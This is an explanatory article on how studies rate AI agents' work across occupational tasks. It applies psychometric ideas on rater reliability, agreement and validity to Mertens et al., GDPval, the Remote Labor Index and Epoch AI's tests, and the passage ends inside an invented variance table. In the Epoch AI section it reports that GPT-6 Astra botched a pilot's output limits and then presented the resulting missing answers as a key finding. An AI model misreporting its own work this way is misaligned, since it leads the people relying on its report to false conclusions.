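# Rating the quality of AI agents' work across thousands of occupational tasks

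## What it means to rate the quality of a piece of work

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to measure how well AI systems do paid work. They gave the systems tasks from real occupations and asked people, usually with experience in the occupation, to judge the results. The main finding is typically the percentage of results that the judges would accept or consider as good as a professional's. These percentages depend on people rating work, a practice that industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, has examined for about a century, mostly by studying how supervisors rate employees.

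Suppose a company needs a new packaging supplier, and a two-page memo compares three candidates on price, delivery time and risk, then recommends one. Three experienced buyers score the memo from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager could use it as it stands. Rater A gives it a 5 because the recommendation comes only on the second page. Rater B gives it a 7. Rater C likes the frank treatment of risk and gives it an 8. The average is 6.67, just below usable, although two of the three buyers rated the memo usable. O'Neill (2017) points out in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* that a mean can mislead when raters disagree.

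Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, written for users of a program for analysing ratings, distinguishes raters who are intended to act as "rating machines" from those intended to act as "independent experts". If the three buyers are meant to be machines, they should give identical scores, so at least two of them have made a mistake. If they are meant to be experts, they may legitimately differ, and the quality of the memo is something like the verdict of competent buyers in general, of whom these three are a small sample. Neither view fits every case. If Rater A gave a 5 because the price total was wrong, the other two missed the error, and averaging the scores hides their mistake.

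### Work without an answer key

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI work, starting from tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. A **task** is a general statement such as "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." A **task instance** is one concrete, self-contained example of a task. In one instance of the checks task, the till has failed, Table 12 wants three separate checks, appetizers are half price before six, and food and alcohol are taxed differently. The **deliverable** is the finished work, here the three checks. A **rater**, either a person or an AI model, scores the deliverable on a **scale**. On the study's scale, scores of 1 to 3 mean "not useful", 4 to 6 mean "useful with edits", 7 means just sufficient without edits, 8 means as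 good as an average worker's, and 9 means better than an average worker's.

The **cut-off** is the lowest score at which a deliverable counts as acceptable, and the **acceptance rate** is the share of deliverables that reach it. In this study, the same ratings gave an acceptance rate of 60% with the cut-off at 7, 49.7% at 8, and 27% at 9.

The checks for Table 12 can almost be graded against an answer key. A $12 plate of calamari costs $6 at half price, and two checks share it, so each should show $3. One AI response put $6 on both, which simple arithmetic shows is wrong. Another instance in the same study asked for a weekend staff roster at a 150-room hotel with a wedding on Saturday, a broken elevator and a limit of 760 working hours. Some of its requirements can also be checked, such as the ten-hour limit on shifts. But many rosters would satisfy every stated rule, and some of them would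 still leave the lobby short of staff when the wedding guests arrive, so judging whether a roster is good takes someone who has run a hotel.

Researchers can avoid raters by choosing tasks that have an answer key. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, had an AI model write practical exams for occupational tasks, each with invented materials, an answer key and a script that scores the submission. Of 2,058 core tasks in business, computing and management, they kept 149, or 7%, as suitable for a credible exam that used only text and no software tools. This figure gives some idea of how much of an occupation is left out when a script scores the work. It doesn't estimate how much office work has a right answer, because the ban on images and tools also excluded tasks.

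The main difference between a rating and a test result is that a rating's measuring instrument includes the rater as well as the scale, according to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a study of employee ratings by an advisory body to the US government. Two clerks who mark the same multiple-choice paper with the same answer key should arrive at the same score. Without a key, changing the rater partly changes the instrument. The Council also rejected the usual contrast between objective and subjective measures of work, since somebody has to judge what to count even when output is countable.

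### Reliability, agreement and validity

Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, treats the buyers' scores with a simple model. Each observed score X is a true score T plus an error E:

X = T + E

T is the average score that the memo would receive from an endless supply of qualified raters. E is whatever made one particular score differ from that average, such as a strict rater, a hurried afternoon or a dislike of long tables. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and have no connection with the true scores. The variances (the usual measure of spread) then add up, and **reliability** is the share of the total that reflects real differences between the things rated:

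reliability = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)]

A reliability figure applies only to a particular set of raters and the particular deliverables they rated. If the true scores of a batch of memos have a variance of 2 and the rating errors also have a variance of 2, reliability is 0.5. If the same raters then score memos that are nearly equal in quality, with a true variance of only 0.5, reliability falls to 0.2, even though the raters are just as careful.

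**Agreement**, by contrast, is how close different raters' ratings of the same deliverable are to each other. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, used invented scores to show that a set of ratings can have either property without the other. The table below does the same for ten memos. Raters A, B and C score memos 1 to 5, of which memo 1 is the supplier comparison, and raters D, E and F score memos 6 to 10.

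| Memo | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Memo | Rater D | Rater E | Rater F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Score of 7 or more | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Score of 7 or more | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A, B and C rank their five memos in the same order, but B always scores them two points higher than A, and C three points higher than A. A company can ask any of the three which memo is best, but if it asks how many are usable, the answer will be 0%, 40% or 60%, depending on whom it asks. D, E and F never differ by more than a point and would accept every memo, but their scores don't help in choosing between memos, since memo 8 is among D's best and E's worst.

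How much it matters that some judges score higher than others depends on how the ratings are used. Tinsley and Weiss constructed an example in which three judges rank ten counselors alike but average 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. The reliability coefficient is 1.00 if the analyst ignores the differences in level and 0.18 if the analyst counts them as error. They advised counting them as error whenever a decision compares things that different judges have rated. Acceptance rates over thousands of tasks involve that comparison, because no single judge can rate every task and the same fixed cut-off applies to every score.

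Both patterns appear in ratings of AI output. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two experts agreed closely on how the plans compared with one another, but one scored them 0.40 points higher on average. The evaluators in *Large Language Model-Assisted Point-in-Time Interpretation of Advanced Hemodynamics in Liver Transplant Recipients* gave almost all 4s and 5s. Their scores were close, but a statistic that compares rank orders came out low because the scores varied too little to produce a clear order.

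**Validity** is how far a rating supports the conclusion drawn from it. Perfectly reliable raters can still give invalid ratings, because the true score T is only the verdict of an imaginary large panel. If buyers as a group tend to overlook wrong totals, T is too high, and adding more buyers will not lower it. The National Research Council retold a case from the Second World War, when the US military selected bombardiers with a test that predicted success in bombardier training. Several years later, concern about hit rates led the psychologist Jenkins to compare test scores with results on bombing runs. He found no correlation, so the scores supported conclusions about training but not about hitting the target.

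In the study by Mertens and colleagues, a score of 7 means that a worker thought a hypothetical manager would take the response without edits. The prompt already contained all the necessary information, so these scores support conclusions about how the system responds to well-specified requests. Concluding that it could do the task inside a company requires further evidence, for example that it can find out which suppliers to compare.

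### Performance appraisal and the criterion problem

Employers have long faced these difficulties. In performance appraisals, supervisors periodically rate employees' work, and the ratings inform decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal. In 2015, Pulakos moderated a debate among industrial-organizational psychologists on whether companies should abandon these ratings. The side that wanted to abolish them cited a survey in which 89% of companies tied pay decisions to ratings.

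Companies rely on ratings largely because they have little else. A 1984 review cited by the National Research Council searched more than fifty years of published research and found 23 studies, covering 3,178 workers, that compared ratings with countable results such as output. Counts also draw attention to concrete results, such as this quarter's sales, and away from work whose benefits come later, such as training junior staff.

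Psychologists call a standard for judging something a criterion, and they call the difficulty of choosing and measuring a good one the "criterion problem". Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, ranked it among the most important and most difficult problems in personnel research. In 1949, the psychologist Thorndike described the ideal, or "ultimate criterion", as the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. The measures that people can take only approximate it.

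A measure of performance can leave out part of what makes the work good, which is called **criterion deficiency**, or include something irrelevant, which is called **criterion contamination**. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates both with grades from military training. Written exams may be deficient because they leave out the handling of equipment, and contaminated because they depend more on verbal ability than the job does. With the supplier memo, a rater's score is deficient if the rater never compares the prices with the original quotes, and it may be contaminated if the attractive layout influences it.

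Whether a memo is good depends on what it is for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) recruited graders to judge AI work from 44 occupations, and they often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. In a slide deck for clients, appearance is part of the job. Organizations also value different things. The armed forces, unlike a car dealership, care about "military bearing" in a mechanic, so the same repair can earn different ratings. Statistics can't determine which features should count toward a rating, so someone has to decide, preferably before the rating starts.

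Contamination biases a study's results most when the irrelevant factor is correlated with what the study is comparing. If newer AI models write more polished prose than older ones, and polish influences raters on tasks where it should not, some of the measured progress will reflect only better polish.

Psychologists have recognized two more biases since 1950. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from SIOP, the field's professional society, lists them alongside deficiency and contamination. The first is that the scale's units are unequal. An average treats every step on the nine-point scale for AI work as equal, but the step from 6 to 7 separates a draft that needs editing from one that can go out, while the step from 1 to 2 separates two useless drafts. The second is wrong weighting, as when a rater lets five small strengths outweigh one fatal error.

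### How far the comparison with employees goes

Like supervisors, people who rate AI work must reduce something with many sides to one number, on a scale whose words each person reads a little differently. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane, in the debate that Pulakos moderated, described one manager who gives scores of 4 and 5 and another who gives 2 and 3. The first may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have better staff, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The same problem arises with two AI systems unless the same person rates both. Findings about how people use scales should therefore carry over to ratings of AI work.

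Other findings, such as those about memory, carry over less well to rating AI work. A supervisor judges a year of someone's conduct from memory and other people's reports, whereas a rater of AI work has the whole deliverable on the screen. But the supervisor may later learn that a supplier the employee recommended went bankrupt, while the rater of an AI memo usually never finds out how its advice would have turned out.

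An AI system can also redo the same task instance from scratch, which an employee cannot do because they remember the first attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade every result, which makes nine comparisons per task and model. Researchers can use this design to separate the variation between a system's attempts from the variation between raters. A single deliverable is only one sample of a system's work, and a system whose memo earned an 8 may produce a 4 on the next run.

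Blind rating is a larger advantage. Supervisors know whom they are rating, and SIOP reports that their liking for a subordinate, their expectations and a shared ethnicity all affect the scores. Its example of contamination is a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning of the employee's top score on a reasoning test. Researchers can withhold such knowledge from people who rate AI work. Mertens and colleagues did not tell their raters that AI models had written the responses. The GDPval graders saw unlabeled files, but the blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

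One source of leniency should be weaker in ratings of AI work, because the rater has no working relationship with the system. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane argued that appraisal fails mainly because of what raters want, and much less because they lack the ability to judge. A manager may be lenient because they share an office with the person being rated, or because they want to secure a raise for a good team.

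Raters still have interests of their own. Someone who suspects that the memo came from an AI that might replace them has a reason to mark it down, while an enthusiast for the technology has a reason to mark it up. Raters also have an interest in finishing quickly. Mertens and colleagues recruited their raters through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and discarded and re-collected about 43% of their initial data for reasons including failed attention checks, near-identical scores for every response, implausible estimates of working time and very little time on the page. Such checks catch people who click through without reading, but they are less likely to catch a rater who skims a competent-looking memo and gives it a 7.

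## How four studies turn AI work into a success rate

A success rate depends on decisions researchers make before any rater sees the work: which tasks to include, what files and tools to give the AI system, and what counts as success. Researchers made these decisions very differently in four studies from 2025 and 2026. In one study, people judged 60% of the AI answers usable without edits, while in another no model met the standard.

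### Text answers to thousands of tasks

Mertens and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, wanted to cover nearly the whole range of US occupations. They began with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, estimate whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least 10%. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) that met this threshold.

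Ten percent is a low threshold, so the study included many tasks that only partly involve writing. This explains the odd-looking result that installation, maintenance and repair had the highest acceptance rate of any job family, at 69.0%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The models produced only the part of a repairer's work that fits into a written answer.

GPT-5 then wrote six instances of every task, each no longer than about 150 words and pitched at the level of an experienced worker. It also checked that each instance represented a meaningful part of the task, required only text output and contained all the necessary information. The researchers regenerated instances that failed these checks, up to ten times, and dropped 232 tasks that still lacked enough valid instances.

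An AI model therefore wrote the assignments that AI models completed. Raters guarded somewhat against artificial assignments, because each first had to confirm that an instance was realistic and representative of the task. But a rater who sees one tidy, plausible request can't tell which messier ones are missing from the pool.

The researchers gave the instances to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, using the same prompt for every model and asking for no more than 700 words. The limit was meant to reduce the raters' workload, and it probably did little harm, because 84% of the answers were shorter than 600 words. Each answer was a single text response to one prompt, so the study doesn't directly measure the performance of AI agents, which work through many steps, open and edit files, operate software and check their own results.

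The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months of experience in the occupation. Each chose a task from a list for that occupation, read one instance of it and rated answers from five different models. The final data contain 60,845 ratings for 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks. That is 5.04 ratings per instance, so nearly every instance had one rater and nearly every answer has only one rating. An average over so many people can still be informative.

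The headline acceptance rate of 60%, with the cut-off at 7, pools all 41 models, including small ones and ones from 2023. The leading models did better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their estimated acceptance rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper dates from July 2026, when the newest model in it was almost a year old.

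Mertens and colleagues also extrapolated the trend and projected acceptance rates of 88% to 97% for most of their tasks by 2030. They consider this an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace.

### Office files compared with a professional's

GDPval, a set of work tasks from OpenAI, covers far fewer occupations in much more depth. To build it, Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work, for a total of 44. They recruited people with at least four years of experience in these occupations, and 14 years on average, to write tasks based on their own work. These people wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and at least three people reviewed each task.

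A GDPval task usually includes input files and requires a file as output. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client. The manager has the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and deliver the quote as an Excel file. Professionals needed seven hours on average for a GDPval task.

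For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Graders from each task's occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, one of them by a professional. They then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model's score is based on nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total.

The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the AI deliverable or called a tie. In the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. It did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. The most common reason for preferring the professional's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions.

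The scores then rose quickly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. Newer models would probably score higher, but published results have not kept up with releases. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

The 74% is the share of comparisons in which the AI's deliverable won or tied, not the share of deliverables that an employer could use. A deliverable can win a comparison and still contain an error that makes it unusable, or lose to excellent work and still be good enough to send. The score is well above parity with the professionals in the study. If a second, equally good professional did all the tasks, graders would prefer each professional's work equally often. If they called a tie in 14% of comparisons, the second professional would win half of the remaining 86%, or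 43%, and would score 43% + 14% = 57%. In general, equal quality gives a score of (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of ties.

The score also depends on how the researchers run the model. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, including by converting files to images and looking at them. The model then inspected its files this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Giving the models less context lowered their performance.

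A few tasks may also get easier as time passes. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume the work is being done at a date that has now passed. One of them is to analyze the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model that does it later can look up what happened.

### Freelance projects and the "reasonable client"

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, and the clients had paid about $600. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photos, along with five animations of the product's features. Another client wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a specific list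 of instruments.

The developers included only projects whose results an evaluator could judge by looking or listening. This favored design, video, audio and similar work over research and writing, so the projects don't represent remote work as a whole. AI models have also tended to be weaker in these favored areas than with text.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished files on its own. Human evaluators then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's. In the original evaluation, three evaluators were told to adopt the perspective of a "reasonable client". The main measure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the human's.

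The two parts of this standard can conflict. A reasonable client who needs a simple animation by Friday might accept one a little worse than a skilled freelancer's, especially if it costs much less. An evaluator who strictly compares the two would count it as a failure. Brand and Burnham raise the related concern that, for both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, little is known about what helps evaluators think like a paying customer and look beyond superficial features.

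At the launch in late 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The highest rate published before July 2026 was 4.17%, or 10 projects, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a repost of the announcement, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, so the Center probably revised the number. No whole number of projects out of 240 gives 16.1%.

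Better scaffolds probably contributed to the increase, along with better models. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work step by step. Brand and Burnham write that in the first evaluations, agents had a total of one hour per project and little of the relevant software. One of the scaffolds ran on Linux, where Photoshop does not work, so agents had to use less capable programs. The developers later installed more software and extended the time limit considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. The models in the July 2026 results had even stronger scaffolds. The published rates don't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

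### An organization tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested AI on its own staff's work. The project began with doubts about what scores such as GDPval's mean. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argued that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. For the project, Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher, tried to give AI tasks from his own job, but it failed at all of them.

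In October 2026, Epoch AI published a larger test with 11 tasks and six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five task areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. This setup tests whether a model can find and use the relevant context when it isn't neatly packaged, which the other three studies mostly leave out.

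Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using a rubric for each task and the standards it applies to its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

They emphasize that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise all of these deliverables if a person had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many other rubric items it met.

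A model can meet most rubric items and still finish few tasks. If a task has 20 items and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. Real items are not independent, and some matter much more than others, but a few remaining errors can still make most deliverables unusable.

The November round had newer models and a similar outcome. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped its general index of AI capabilities.

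The people who set the standard know the work unusually well, which makes the verdicts credible for Epoch AI. But the results come from a handful of tasks at one organization, so they are hard to extend to an insurance office or a hospital. The requirement to meet the whole rubric on the first attempt is also strict. A new employee's first drafts would probably need revision too, although an employee, unlike the models, can ask a colleague before handing in the work.

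### Why the rates can differ without contradiction

The table shows the main choices and results. The result for GDPval is the highest that Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026.

| Study | Tasks | Raters | Ratings per deliverable | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 6,648 O\*NET tasks, answered in text | Workers with at least six months in the occupation | One, with few exceptions | A manager would accept it without edits | 60.0% across 41 models |
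| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them in the main results | Experienced professionals from the occupation | Three in the 2025 paper | At least as good as a professional's deliverable | 47.6% for the best model in 2025, 74% by February 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety (Remote Labor Index) | 240 completed freelance projects | Human evaluators in the role of a "reasonable client" | Three in the original evaluation | At least as good as the freelancer's deliverable | 2.5% for the best agent at launch, 15.8% in July 2026 |
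| Hong and colleagues; Hong (Epoch AI) | Epoch AI's own work, 11 tasks in October 2026 | Epoch AI, grading by hand | Not stated in the October summary | Good enough for Epoch AI to hand over the task | Best models met 65% of rubric items in October; no model met the standard in November |

The models differ from row to row, but this can't account for most of the spread. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index and GDPval with APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law from the company Mercor. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both the Remote Labor Index (4%) and APEX-Agents (30%). It had no official GDPval score, but it would probably have scored above 70%, because in an outside version of GDPval with an AI judge it clearly outperformed a version of GPT-5.2 that had officially scored 71%.

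The freelance projects took 29 hours on average and the GDPval tasks seven, but this difference in length may explain only a small part of the gap. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the median task takes a person 2.75 hours, and a task ten times as long has an acceptance rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. Their fitted curve gives about 60% for a task of 2.75 hours and about 54% for one of 29 hours. The same relationship may not hold for freelance projects, because a long written task and a long animation project are difficult for different reasons.

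The form of the work is a more plausible cause. A model can answer a request for text directly, but to produce an animation, an agent has to operate unfamiliar software, keep a product's shape consistent between scenes, and notice visual mistakes in its own output. It can also fail completely in many more ways, such as by delivering a file that does not open. Epoch AI's tasks also require deciding what matters, and on those tasks the models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments.

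The studies' standards differ, so the same work can correctly count as a success under one and a failure under another. Suppose an AI system writes the memo about packaging suppliers, and an experienced buyer thinks a manager could use it as is. On the nine-point scale of Mertens and colleagues, the memo gets a 7 and counts as a success. If a professional's memo also warns that one supplier is deeply in debt, graders will prefer it, and the AI memo counts as a loss under the GDPval method. If that warning is one of ten items on a rubric, the AI memo meets 90% of the rubric but still falls short of a standard like Epoch AI's.

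Similar success rates can be as misleading as different ones. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, 49.7% of answers were at least as good as an average worker's, and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved 47.6% on GDPval. These rates could easily have been far apart, because they measure different things. The 49.7% is an average over 41 models, whose short text answers were compared with the work of a worker the rater had to imagine. The 47.6% is for the best model in the GDPval paper, and the comparison was with files that experienced professionals had actually spent hours making.

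Researchers also affect the rate by choosing which tasks to keep. Mertens and colleagues removed tasks for which GPT-4 predicted AI would be of little use, which probably raised their acceptance rate compared with a sample of all work. Mercor used AI models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, which had the opposite effect. Epoch AI, which now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work, dropped that task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Keeping the task would probably have raised the models' average.

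## How much of a rating reflects the work and how much the rater

A success rate also depends on who rates each piece of work. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, nearly every answer has a single score, and another worker from the same occupation might have given a 5 where the first gave a 7. Psychologists have long studied the equivalent problem in companies by comparing the scores two supervisors give the same employees.

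### How far two supervisors concur

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of overall performance correlate at .52 on average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

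In the model X = T + E, this correlation is also the reliability of one supervisor's rating, meaning the fraction of the rating's variance that comes from T. This is because two supervisors' scores for an employee contain the same T but separate errors, so the only variance they have in common is Var(T). Under this model, about half of the variance in a supervisor's ratings reflects differences between employees that a second supervisor would also see, and the rest comes from that particular supervisor or the occasion. The figure does not mean that two supervisors give the same score to 52% of employees.

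Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt also found that, in every comparison, raters were more consistent with themselves than with each other. A supervisor who always marks down quiet employees will do so again next month, so a researcher who checks raters only against their own earlier scores will overestimate how reliable the ratings are.

The estimate of .52 stood for almost three decades. Then Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, combined 132 independent samples and arrived at .65. They weighted the samples differently, using the Morris estimator, which accounts for how much the studies differ from one another as well as how precise each one is, and so keeps very large samples from dominating the average. When the studies differ a lot, it moves toward weighting them equally, which can change the average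 considerably. For example, if one sample of 10,000 employees has a reliability of .50 and twenty samples of 100 employees each have .70, weighting by the number of employees gives an average of .53, and weighting all samples equally gives .69.

Zhou and colleagues consider the overall average a poor guide. Reliability was .57 for managers and .68 for other employees, and they recommend using a figure for the specific job or organization. Supervisors disagree more about managers, perhaps because managerial work is harder to observe and its standards are less obvious. If the same holds for AI work, raters should agree less about a business strategy than about the restaurant checks for Table 12.

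### What is peculiar to the rater

A correlation between two raters' scores shows how much the scores have in common but not what makes up the rest. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, broke down the rest using two data sets, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from seven people: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager themselves. With this many raters and aspects, a statistical model can separate a rater's general tendencies from random error, because those tendencies affect all of that rater's scores and nobody else's.

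These tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in the first data set and 53% in the second. That was more than twice as much as the managers' performance, both in general and on the specific aspects, which accounted for 21% and 25%. Random error accounted for 11% and 18%.

Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, reanalyzed ratings of 2,350 managers from a 1998 study and added ratings of another 22,420. They again found that the largest part of the variation in ratings, 55% on average, was specific to the individual rater. The raw correlations show the same pattern. In the larger sample, one rater's scores for different aspects of a manager's performance correlated at .81 on average, while different raters' scores for the same aspect correlated at .21. Even scores from two bosses correlated at only .28 to .36. That is well below the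 .52 for ratings of overall performance, but the figures are not directly comparable because these scores covered separate aspects of managers' work and were meant to help the managers develop.

In both analyses, raters have about the same proportion of the variance in common (31% and 32%), but the explanations differ. Scullen and colleagues attributed most of it to the manager's performance and only about 8% of the variance to the rater's position as boss, peer or subordinate. Hoffman and colleagues attributed 22% to position, 7% to performance on specific aspects and about 4% to general performance. They argue that the earlier statistical model overstates the role of performance when the views of bosses, peers and subordinates overlap strongly, as they did here. How much of the shared variance counts as performance rather than a shared point of view depends on the model, and we can't tell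 from the scores alone which of the bosses' judgments were accurate.

Raters of AI work usually come from a single position too. If buyers score the memo about packaging suppliers, their scores may be similar because they all think like buyers, while the manager who has to act on the memo might look for something else.

### The gain from averaging several raters

If raters' errors are independent, averaging reduces them. The mean of k raters' scores for one memo contains the same true score T, while the variance of the error falls to Var(E)/k. The reliability of the mean is therefore

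R(k) = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)/k]

Writing R for the reliability of one rater and expressing both variances as shares of the total, so that Var(T) = R and Var(E) = 1 − R, turns this into the Spearman–Brown formula:

R(k) = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

With R = .52 and three raters, the result is 1.56 / 2.04, or .76. With nine raters, it is 4.68 / 5.16, or .91.

| Number of raters averaged | Starting from .52 | Starting from .65 |
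|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .65 |
| 2 | .68 | .79 |
| 3 | .76 | .85 |
| 5 | .84 | .90 |
| 9 | .91 | .94 |

The scores in the study by Mertens and colleagues have a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If their reliability were .52, the error in a single score would have a standard deviation of 1.94 × √0.48, or about 1.3 points, which is enough to put many deliverables on the wrong side of a cut-off at 7. Averaging the scores of nine raters would reduce that error to about 0.45 points.

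The formula requires all k raters to score the same deliverable. GDPval's nine comparisons for each model and task cover three different deliverables, so the .91 wouldn't apply to them even if the graders had given scores instead of preferences.

The formula also treats everything that raters share as part of the true score. If Hoffman and colleagues are right, averaging more bosses' ratings of a manager brings the result closer to the bosses' shared view, which only partly reflects the manager's performance.

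### Whether a rater's habits count as error

Psychologists have argued about this treatment of raters because it affects how well hiring tests appear to predict performance. A test may correlate at only .25 with supervisors' ratings partly because the ratings are unreliable. To estimate the test's correlation with performance itself, researchers often divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability. A lower reliability therefore gives a higher corrected correlation, .35 if the reliability is .52 and .31 if it is .65.

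Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, objected that the correction assumes random error, whereas a supervisor's habits are systematic. They argued that the correlation between raters could overestimate reliability if two supervisors have talked about an employee and share the same mistaken impression. It could underestimate reliability if one supervisor sees an employee's sales calls and the other sees the paperwork, since both may be accurate and still give different scores.

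Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt defended their approach in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000). They argued that whether supervisors share a mistaken impression is a question of validity, which their critics had confused with reliability. They also denied that the classical model can deal only with momentary random error, and argued that the objections, if sound, would rule out measurement models throughout psychology, including the one their critics preferred. Murphy and DeShon replied in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that their opponents were treating raters like parallel versions of one test, and that a more general model that separates the sources of variance is more realistic.

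For acceptance rates, whether a buyer's strictness counts as error depends on the claim. If the claim is about what competent buyers in general would accept, one buyer's unusual strictness is an error even if it never varies, so the defenders' reading works well here. But if the strictness never varies, a thousand more scores from the same buyer won't reduce that error, while one score from each of a thousand buyers will. A single number such as .52 can't show this difference, so even someone who thinks .52 is a proper reliability has a good reason to use the more general model.

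### Splitting a rating into its sources

This model comes from **generalizability theory**, which divides the variance of scores among all the sources a researcher can identify. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain it with students who answer essay prompts and raters who grade the answers. For AI work, the systems correspond to the students and the task instances to the prompts.

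Suppose several systems complete the same instances and every rater scores every deliverable. Each score is then the sum of a grand mean and seven effects. The table gives an invented variance for each effect. These variances add to 3.8, close to the total variance of 3.76 in the study by Mertens and colleagues, but nobody knows how that total divides among the effects.

| Source | What it means | Invented variance |
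|---|---|---|
| System | One system does better work than another overall | 0.2 |
| Task instance | The supplier memo is harder than the hotel roster for every system | 0.3 |
| Rater | One rater scores everything higher than another does | 1.2 |
| System × task | One system is relatively good at memos, another at rosters | 0.4 |
| System × rater | A rater likes one system's style more than other raters do | 0.2 |
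| Task × rater | A rater is stricter about memos than about rosters | 0.5 |
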